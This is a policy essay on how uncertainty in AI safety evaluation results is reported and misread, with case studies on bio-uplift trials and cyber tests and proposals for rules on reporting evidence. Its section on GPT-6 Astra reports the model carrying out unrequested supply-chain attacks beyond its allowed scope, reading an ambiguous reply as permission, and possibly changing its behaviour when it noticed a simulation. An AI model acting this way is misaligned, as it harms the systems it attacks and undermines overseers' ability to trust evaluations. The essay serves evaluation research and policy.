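The review found only one study that connected spin with real decisions. That study compared published articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's own reviews of the same trials. Of 16 trials without positive results, 3 had articles with spin, and the FDA had judged all three trials questionable or negative. Three trials are too few to prove much, and the comparison doesn't show that officials can resist a slanted article. But officials who examine the underlying results don't have to rely on the article. The EU's AI Office could also examine the results directly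 if it uses its power to request a developer's evaluation data.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers might fear that publishing a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

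In the first experiment, some people read a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed in the UK. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a verbal warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal warning. Across all four experiments, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague verbal warning lowered both kinds of trust more.

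Readers hardly noticed words such as "estimated", so a developer that writes "an estimated 12%" has probably told the public nothing about uncertainty.

A later study with a larger sample found similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

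These averages can hide disagreement between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes American studies of environmental risks in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, while more educated women wanted to see it.

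The results on understanding are less encouraging than those on trust. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. Readers who understood a range would doubt a number more when the range was wider. But people mostly noticed that there was a range and ignored its width, which had only a small effect on how uncertain they thought the number was. That effect fell just short of statistical significance.

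The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide because they had nothing to compare it with. Few people know whether an uncertainty of 142,000 is large for an unemployment figure. A danger threshold might provide that comparison, but none of these experiments included one.

The BBC experiment has a similar gap. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers also saw that the new figure could be anywhere between 3.7% and 4.1%. Those readers rated the figure as slightly less certain than the others did, but trusted it just as much. A reader who understood the range might have wondered whether unemployment had risen at all, but the survey had no question about that.

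### From patients and professors to readers of AI reports

| What readers saw | Who they were | What happened | Likely to hold for AI safety reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals instead of p values | Students and researchers | Fewer mistook "not significant" for "no effect", but most misreadings remained | Yes, for technical readers |
| Only the uncertainty of an average | The public and professionals | They overrated the effect on individuals | Yes, for uplift studies |
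| The spread of individual results | The public | Estimates were closer to the truth | Probably, for uplift studies |
| Natural frequencies | Mostly patients and the public | Better judgement when they had to combine rates | Probably, for grader errors |
| A standard table of benefits and harms | The public | Better understanding and choices | Only if the figures relate to real harm |
| Favourable wording | Cancer researchers | They rated the treatment more highly | Yes, unless readers check the data themselves |
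| A numerical range | The public | Little loss of trust, but little attention to width | Yes for trust; a threshold might help with width |

The findings about researchers probably apply best to AI evaluation, because the people who evaluate AI models and many of the officials who supervise them have similar training. The findings also suggest that hiring experienced staff won't prevent misreadings unless someone checks how those staff interpret the statistics.

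Most participants in these experiments answered alone, in a few minutes, with nothing at stake. An official at the AI Office can consult a statistician or question the developer, so the experiments may be too pessimistic about regulators. They better represent a journalist on deadline or a customer skimming a system card. Hofman and colleagues chose measures suited to people making their own decisions and note that a policymaker may care more about the average, so an error that costs a patient money might matter less to a regulator. The AI policy staff in interview studies are closer to the real readers than the participants in any of these experiments.

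The drug facts box finding is the hardest to apply to AI safety evaluations. The box reports results from trials that measured what patients care about, such as whether their memory improved. A safety evaluation usually measures something further removed from the harm. A reader may fully understand GPT-6 Astra's virology score and its interval without knowing how many more people could make a biological weapon with the model's help. The reader can compare the score with the expert average and OpenAI's threshold, but can't work out the risk from those comparisons.

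Who fills in the box also matters. Researchers with no stake in the drug wrote the aducanumab box, whereas AI developers describe their own results. A standard table would limit what developers could leave out, but they would still choose the tests and write the sentence that most people remember.

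## How have AI safety results been read in practice?

The most detailed evidence on how people read AI evaluation results comes from interviews with about a dozen people who use them at work. In published accounts of particular results, journalists, bloggers and specialists drew conflicting conclusions from the same numbers and rarely quoted sentences that included an uncertainty interval.

### What policy readers asked for

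Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed possible users of their reporting tool. The abstract reports 10 interviews, but the table of participants lists 12 people. Seven had technical jobs, such as evaluating models at a company. Two others ran evaluations for government in North America, and one headed an evaluation team at a European government agency. Only the remaining two, an EU policy assistant and the policy head of a non-profit, had no technical role, so much of what the paper reports about policy readers comes from people who prepare results for them.

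The interviewers asked about each person's role, then asked, "When you look at evaluation results, what are you trying to decide?" Next, they asked what information people needed, what was usually missing, and how people judged whether an evaluation was good. Participants then tried the tool while thinking aloud and rated how well it met their needs.

All the policy interviewees said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together the technical details. The interviewees also all cared about who had reported a result. In the tool's data, 98.2% of model-test pairs have scores from only one party, so readers usually can't compare scores from different sources. Scores can differ a lot between sources. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

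In response, the tool opens with a plain-language summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended audience. A reader might learn that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model, which is easier to absorb than a list of missing settings. But if a test has a small sample, an unrealistic design and a weak grader, the summary can present only one of these as the main caveat. None of the tool's four warning signals covers sampling error. One flags scores from different organisations that are more than 5% apart, whether the test has 50 questions or 5,000. This ignores sampling variation, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

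The interviews show what readers want, which may differ from what would help them. The interview guide doesn't mention uncertainty, and the researchers didn't show participants a result and ask what it meant. They recruited people through their own networks and tested a tool they had built. One participant called it "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results, and another praised the time it saved. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed critical views.

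Published accounts show how writers have summarized AI safety results for readers who want a takeaway. The cases below are prominent results with several accounts to compare, so they can't show how often misreadings occur. The accounts also don't show what their writers understood, because a journalist may have cut an interval for space and an editor may have written the headline.

### GPT-4 and biological threats

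In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological threat. Biology experts and students used web search, either alone or with GPT-4, and graders scored their answers out of 10. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

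OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and added that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. "At most" sets an upper limit, which a nonsignificant result can't establish by itself. The limit depends on the upper end of the confidence interval, but the summary paragraph that others quoted gave only the averages. If the data were also compatible with a gain of 2 points, "at most mild" would be too reassuring.

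Readers interpreted the study differently. A forum post quoted the gains under the headline *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter article, reported "negligible additional risk". VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* said GPT-4 posed no substantial risk compared with the internet, but kept the warning that the finding wasn't conclusive. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* emphasized the possible risk, but also said it was not yet time to panic.

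Reading the result as "no effect" is the clearest error, and Fidler's students made it less often when they saw confidence intervals. DailyAI's "maybe" is arguably closer to the evidence than "negligible", because the average gains were all positive and the study couldn't rule out larger ones.

Critics of OpenAI's study mainly objected to a correction that had changed which results counted as statistically significant, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Researchers use such corrections when they make many comparisons, because some will look significant by chance. OpenAI measured five aspects of performance across five stages of the process. With 25 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there would be a 72% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each result would need a p value below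 0.002.

The correction reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real effect. This may suit drug approval, where a false alarm would put a useless treatment on the market, but it suits a safety evaluation much less well. The critics' complaint was therefore reasonable, but removing the correction would still have given readers only a yes-or-no verdict. An interval for each main difference would have shown how large a gain was consistent with the data, whichever threshold readers preferred.

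Walsh also thought that "mild uplift" might overstate the result, because participants had only looked for information, not made anything. This objection implies that OpenAI overstated the danger, whereas the objection to the correction implies that OpenAI understated it. Better statistics could help settle the dispute over the correction, but the dispute over "mild uplift" needs a laboratory test.

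### Four novices against five

Two years later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

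Novices' success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the lower end, access to AI would cut novices' success rate by about three quarters. At the upper end, it would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been about 1.2, which would have reversed the direction of the headline finding.

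The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's low success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore also pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The first interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

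There were other signs of a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models from mid-2025 did not substantially raise the share of novices who finished complex laboratory work, but that novices who had the models did modestly better. The interval for the main outcome does not rule out a rise from 6.6% to 17%, so the first conclusion is too strong if that rise would count as substantial. They note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful, so readers have no agreed size to compare the interval with. They are more careful in the discussion section, where they say that low completion rates limit what the main result can show and warn against using the trial as an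 estimate of the worst-case risk.

The second half of the conclusion is easier to leave out. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that AI "provided no significant uplift" and that four people with AI had finished the core tasks, one fewer than in the other group. The passage gives no interval, but the counts indicate some of the uncertainty that an interval would show. A reader who sees four against five can guess that chance played a large part, whereas "5.2% against 6.6%" looks more precise than it is.

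The article described the trial as a sign that models still have some way to go as laboratory assistants. That is fair, since about 95% of the people who had AI didn't finish. The trial supports this conclusion much better than it supports the claim that AI made no difference.

The same article also reported that novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert average. It said such results had influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards, and that the companies could no longer rule out their models helping untrained people to develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is a cautious standard for uncertain evidence. If developers applied it to the laboratory trial, the trial's wide interval would be a reason to keep the safeguards despite the finding of "no significant uplift".

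Specialists can also oversimplify the result. In a later analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that the AI models had often given participants incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Their title, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, presupposes that there was no uplift, although the trial's pooled estimate favours a modest benefit. A title has little room for an interval, and the finding about incorrect advice holds whether or not there was some uplift.

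The opening chart shows the accuracy of AI advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. Anyone who cites the trial today is therefore citing evidence about older models, and neither of the trial's intervals accounts for the change in models.

### "At least 16 hours"

METR's 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview presents the same problem as OpenAI's "at most". METR reported the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Anyone who sees only "at least 16 hours" will take 16 hours as the minimum, but the lower end of the interval is about half that.

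The phrase "at least" seems to reflect METR's view that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It would then describe a limit of the test, while the interval describes uncertainty in the estimate. Quoting the phrase without the interval makes a stronger claim than METR's data support. If a policy required extra safeguards at 12 hours, a reader who saw only the phrase would conclude that the model had clearly passed that point, though the interval leaves room for doubt. The estimate also doesn't show that Mythos Preview outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol, whose lowest estimate was 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

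A reader who saw only the interval, "8.5 to 55 hours", might still trust the upper end, which is far beyond the range METR considers measurable. The interval and the measurable range need to be reported together, with a sentence explaining why they differ.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It didn't give the number of runs or any uncertainty intervals.

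If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, and the next is 96. The table shows what 48 independent runs would imply.

| Model | Reported rate | Completed attacks in 48 runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 14 | 18% to 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 3 | 2% to 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% to 7% |

On these assumptions, the data support the main finding that Astra's attack rate is higher than Sol's. The difference is 23 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 37. But a journalist who wrote that Astra was "almost five times as likely" to attack would be overstating the result, because the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.4 to 15. The data also don't show that GPT-5.5 behaved better than Sol, since the difference between Sol's three attacks and GPT-5.5's none could easily be chance.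 A reader who saw only the percentages might infer a steady rise across the three models, but there is good evidence for only the second increase, from Sol to Astra.

Other summaries had even fewer numbers. In its list of publications, AISI says that Astra attacks "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* likewise reports that Astra had a higher rate than its predecessors, but doesn't give the rate. Both statements are true and avoid false precision, but readers can't tell from them whether the problem is rare or common.

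The more serious risk is that readers will misunderstand what the 29.2% is a percentage of. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, and according to Punto Informatico, the testers also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The figure is therefore a rate in one deliberately difficult situation, and customers can't use it to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work.

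Help Net Security's headline, which includes the words "despite being told not to", could also mislead readers about the 29.2% figure. That rate seems to come from tests with the original instructions, but readers could easily attribute it to the tests AISI ran after rewriting them to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still "occasionally" completed attacks under the rewritten instructions. The article doesn't give a rate for those tests, which is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model with explicit limits.

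Astra also often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval. A count of completed attacks doesn't show whether a model misread an ambiguous answer or ignored a refusal, and a developer would fix those two faults differently.

Help Net Security did keep the caveat that AISI considered most important, that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Journalists can state a caveat like this in an ordinary sentence, but they have to explain an interval as well as give the number, and they can report one only if the source provides it.

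The result also appears to conflict with OpenAI's finding, in its system card for Astra, that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in a particular situation. OpenAI was describing its alignment evaluations as a whole, while AISI studied one type of failure and drew on earlier incidents to design its test. A regulator who read only one of the documents would form a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was, and intervals around both results would not explain the disagreement.

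Punto Informatico reported that OpenAI had suspended the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for the same reason. Even if the behaviour was similar, that doesn't show that AISI's percentages affected the decision, because OpenAI might have acted on a single serious incident.

### When the run counts survive

Writers can also turn a small difference into a ranking. On an earlier set of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described GPT-5.5 as "ahead" on these tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* said the two models had similar abilities.

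The Decoder's wording is better supported. AISI's suite had 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 had counted towards these averages, the 2.8-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way by the usual formula. On the 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10, which reverses the order. "Ahead" accurately describes the two averages, but a customer choosing between the models would probably take it to mean more.

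A later test, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, shows what can go wrong when journalists report run counts properly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 74% to 100%, so there is little doubt that this model, the newest of the three, can usually complete the test.

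A set-up error by AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explained the error near the start and distinguished breaking into a network from starting inside it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported the 12 successes but left out the error and said the model "broke in on the first try".

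Engadget also repeated AISI's point that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities. Readers who aren't told about the error may conclude that the models can at least break into such a network from outside. The test can't show this, because the models started with an advantage. A rule requiring run counts and intervals would have made no difference to the Engadget article, which needed one more sentence about the starting position.

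The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also responded to the result. According to Engadget, it called the result "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. One of its technology chiefs said none of the advice was new. The gap between 12 successes and none is large enough to justify concern with or without an interval. Mathur's explanation of the set-up error would be more useful than an interval to an organisation deciding whether to spend on keeping attackers out or on limiting what they can do once inside.

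## What kind of rule would be most likely to improve interpretation?

The most promising rule would require developers to set a threshold before testing, show that the model falls below it, and have an outsider check the assumptions behind the test. A list of required statistics would be easier to write and enforce, but such lists did little to change the conclusions in medical and psychology journals. Nobody has compared rules for AI safety reports in an experiment, so the entries in this table are judgements based on how each rule would work and on evidence from other fields.

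| Rule | Reported | Calculated correctly | Understood | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of required statistics | Yes | Only if someone checks | Little effect | Little effect |
| Threshold and analysis fixed before testing | Yes | Less room to pick a convenient method | Gives readers a point of comparison | Yes, if missing the target has a stated consequence |
| Standard format with a plain-language conclusion | Yes | No effect | Yes, if designers test it on readers | Perhaps, for readers in a hurry |
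| Access to raw outputs | Little effect | Yes | Experts only | Through the regulator |
| Stated assumptions checked by an auditor | Yes, including flaws outside the interval | Yes, if the auditor recalculates | Yes, if the auditor writes clearly | Yes, if release depends on the auditor's view |

### What a list of statistics leaves open

An official can check in minutes whether a report includes a sample size, an interval and a grader error rate. Developers would also need to do little extra work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a template with 22 entries and argues that laboratories already hold the data to fill it in. That claim is a little optimistic, because one entry requires results from a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, but most of the others are counts and short calculations.

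Lists are also easy to game. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, lists 52 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. One is to inflate the number of prompts by combining each with many jailbreak tactics. A developer could turn 50 prompts into 1,000 this way and publish a very narrow interval. Similarly, if an expert attacks a model with 100 messages, each building on the last, a developer could report a sample size of 100, though Kaur counts that as one trial.

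A developer can also present a complete report as proof of a good test. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, and more statistics would not supply that explanation. But as McCaslin and colleagues argue, a full report at least lets outsiders spot a test's flaws. This helps a competent critic, but not a journalist who sees only that the report includes every required item.

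Even a careful author can complete a reporting checklist and still misstate a result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for papers at a leading machine-learning conference, with a question about confidence intervals. In its invented example of a good submission, safety training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, and the difference has a 95% interval. The rate rose, so "reduces" is presumably a slip, but the example would still earn a "yes" on the question about intervals.

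### Who has to prove what

Suppose a rule counts a dangerous capability as present only if the model's success rate is significantly above 5%. If the true rate is 20%, a developer that runs the test ten times will miss the capability about 68% of the time, because significance requires three successes. With 100 runs, significance requires ten successes, and the developer will miss the capability less than 1% of the time. A developer that wants to release its model therefore does best by testing as little as the rule allows.

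The incentive changes if the developer must instead show that the rate is below 5%. With no successes at all, the number of runs it needs is:

runs = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 58.4, so at least 59

Ten runs are never enough to pass, even with no successes. With more runs, the developer of a safe model can pass despite an occasional success, such as one in 93 runs or four in 181.

| Runs | Capability presumed absent: chance that a model with a 20% rate passes | Capability presumed present: chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
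|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 0% |
| 59 | 4% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 74% |
| 181 | Under 0.01% | 96% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set out the statistics for this second kind of rule in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). They applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

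They also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. With the simplest correction, a developer testing for ten capabilities would need 104 runs without a success on each, instead of 59. Unlike the correction in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, this one makes it harder to conclude that the model is safe, which is more sensible if the aim is caution.

Developers can save runs by checking results as they arrive, if they choose the stopping rule beforehand. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, a sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In a simple version, the tester tracks how many times more likely the results are under a 5% success rate than under a 1% rate. Each failed attempt multiplies that ratio by about 0.96, and each success multiplies it by 5. The model passes if the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails if it rises to 19, which keeps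 the chances of a wrong pass and a wrong fail at roughly 5% each. A model with no successes passes after 72 runs, and each success adds about 39 more. A model with a true rate of 1% would need about 110 runs on average, compared with 181 for a fixed-length test of similar accuracy.

Without such limits, developers could also game the rule by checking early. If a developer repeated the ordinary test after every run and stopped as soon as the model passed, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass within 153 runs about 11% of the time, instead of 5%.

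### A precedent from wastewater

American regulators have already reversed the burden of proof in wastewater testing. Sewage plants need permits to discharge wastewater, and laboratories check whether it harms small organisms such as water fleas. Traditionally, laboratories presumed the water harmless unless they found a significant effect. The newer Test of Significant Toxicity presumes it harmful. EPA's *Comparison of Statistical Approaches Applied to the Ceriodaphnia dubia Chronic Toxicity Method* explains that a sample passes only if the data reject the hypothesis that the organisms' response differs from a control group's by more than 25%.

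The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Module 6* (2024), part of a training course, says that its test, which presumes toxicity, gives permit holders an incentive to produce high-quality results with high statistical power. Critics argue in *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* that this presumption increases the risk of false permit violations. California nevertheless wrote it into its statewide rules, which were at issue in *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025).

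The critics' objection applies to AI too. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail the 59-run test 45% of the time, even though its rate is well below the threshold. The developer can reduce that risk by testing more, but this costs money. Fifty-nine attempts at a short question are cheap, whereas AISI gave models only ten attempts at its 32-step network attack. A small company could fairly complain that only rich companies can afford to prove their models safe.

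The best reply is that a developer doesn't have to prove that a capability is absent. It can add safeguards as if the capability were present, or it can make a weaker claim. For example, ten runs without a success support the claim that the success rate is below 26%. California also exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its reporting duties. The reply is less convincing for a small company that releases its model for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. That company would have to pay for more tests or hold the model back.

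### What more runs cannot prove

For rare harms, the required number of runs quickly becomes impractical.

| The developer must show that the rate is below | Runs needed with no successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. She concludes that for very rare harms, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A regulator that set a threshold of 0.01% without recognizing this limit on benchmarks would in effect ban the model or, more likely, encourage developers to find a way around the rule.

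A developer that must show a low success rate also benefits from weak elicitation. It could run 59 attempts with poor prompts and a small token budget and record no successes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the testers' prompts succeed only a quarter as often as a skilled attacker's would, 59 runs without a success rule out attacker success rates above 20%, rather than above 5%.

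A rule could address this by requiring a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the ability. Kaur adds that the test must distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so readers wouldn't see the difference if a list required only that rate.

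### Fixing the threshold before the test

A developer that sets its threshold and scoring rule after seeing the results can choose the ones that favor it. For instance, if a safety policy had required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 100 hours, METR's choice of how to score cheating would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them. A developer that had filed its rule with a regulator beforehand could not change it unnoticed.

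Someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Kaur derives this from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe before the test, the results must lower the odds of danger by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model would give harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5% of the time, this takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer under her assumptions. Officials may disagree with the figure of 100, but they can debate it openly.

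Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why such thresholds are hard to apply. They can be abstract, and testers can't run the tests constantly. Testers also can't check whether an amateur could really build a bioweapon with the model, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. A pass mark on a substitute is therefore partly a convention. AISI adds that confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability should fall as its results approach the danger threshold, so a report should give the distance from the threshold as well as the verdict.

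Detailed rules could also fix methods too early. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) calls the science "nascent and evolving", and researchers still disagree about basics. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski are still working out when a limited set of tests can certify a broad ability, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. If a law named one formula and one benchmark, developers might have to use them long after better ones appeared.

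Legislators can mostly avoid locking in outdated methods if the law states the question developers must answer and leaves the method to guidance that officials revise. McCaslin and colleagues expect their own standard to need updates. MLCommons requires companies that publish results from a withdrawn version of its benchmark to label those results obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. Filing an analysis plan in advance doesn't lock in a method for later tests, because each plan binds one developer for one test. Frequent revisions make it harder to compare models from different years, but that seems a smaller problem than using a bad test for a decade.

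### A conclusion that readers can repeat back

AILuminate grades AI systems on five levels from Poor to Excellent, so that people without technical training can use the results. Its list of failures includes users not reading the disclaimers and not understanding how the scores are displayed. Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers wherever the results appear and revising them until users "can express knowledge of the limitations". They also suggest testing the display on its intended users or restricting it to experts.

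Testing whether readers understand a format is a much better standard than asking whether they like it, as the interviews about Evaluation Cards mainly did. A regulator could show the draft format to journalists and officials, ask them what the result means, and revise the text until most of them answer correctly. Being on the list doesn't prove that the remedy works for AI results, but trials of drug facts boxes suggest that a short, well-designed table can help.

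A grade also discards information. Another problem on the list is failing to carry uncertainty from the underlying scores into the grade. If a system scores just above the cutoff between two grades, a second test could easily change its grade, and a reader who sees only the word "Good" would not know that.

A format is safer if the strength of the evidence limits what the developer may conclude. Kaur proposes a "claims ladder" that does this. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If a dangerous model would show the harm about 1% of the time, the developer may claim that the result lowers the odds of danger at least tenfold. If the harm of concern occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer may claim only that the rate is probably below 1 in 174. The statement "we observed no harmful outputs" would be true in both cases but would hide this difference.

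### Reanalysis without publishing the hazard

Readers can correct a calculation if they have the raw outputs, but not if they have only the five random samples under the EU Code of Practice. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, shows why totals may not be enough. According to Kaur, the card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, so the share of harmful responses also matters. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Readers cannot determine the actual number from the card.

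Publishing the outputs of a bioweapons test could help someone build a bioweapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose that authors publish whatever is safe to publish and show the rest to a small group of trusted reviewers, who would examine it in confidence, as ethics boards do with patient data. If even that is too dangerous, authors could still describe the result, but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

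The last condition also discourages developers from exaggerating the danger of disclosure, because they can't make the claim they most want to make if they choose secrecy. The main difficulty is finding reviewers, since few people are qualified and some of them work at the laboratories under review. The proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. The EU's AI Office can already request more samples, so for Model Reports the shortage of staff is probably a bigger obstacle than the danger of disclosure.

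### Assumptions that an outsider checks

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulation to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, they identify three:

- The developer has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
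- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Another seven concern forecasts about future models, such as whether warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop. Developers would publish the list unless publishing it would be dangerous, and outside experts would review it. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, development would have to halt.

This would cover the errors that intervals leave out, but applying it strictly could stop a lot of work. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. A regulator unwilling to halt development could adopt their milder point that, without such justification, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests.

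An outside check can find problems in how a developer presents its evidence, as a recent review did. In February 2026, Anthropic reported very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the risk could be large even if every employee chose it. Anthropic had also written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR's updated review assumes that Anthropic will correct this.

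Requiring a confidence interval would not have helped. For 0 employees out of 16, the exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 21%, but it describes the share of employees who hold an opinion, not the chance that the opinion is wrong. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the model's months in public use.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, although it made no redactions. A mandate could remove that right. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that auditors should choose their own metrics and see confidential material, and that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions stop being true. They also worry that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests this worry is justified. An auditor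 is most useful when a regulator reads the findings and can delay a release because of them.

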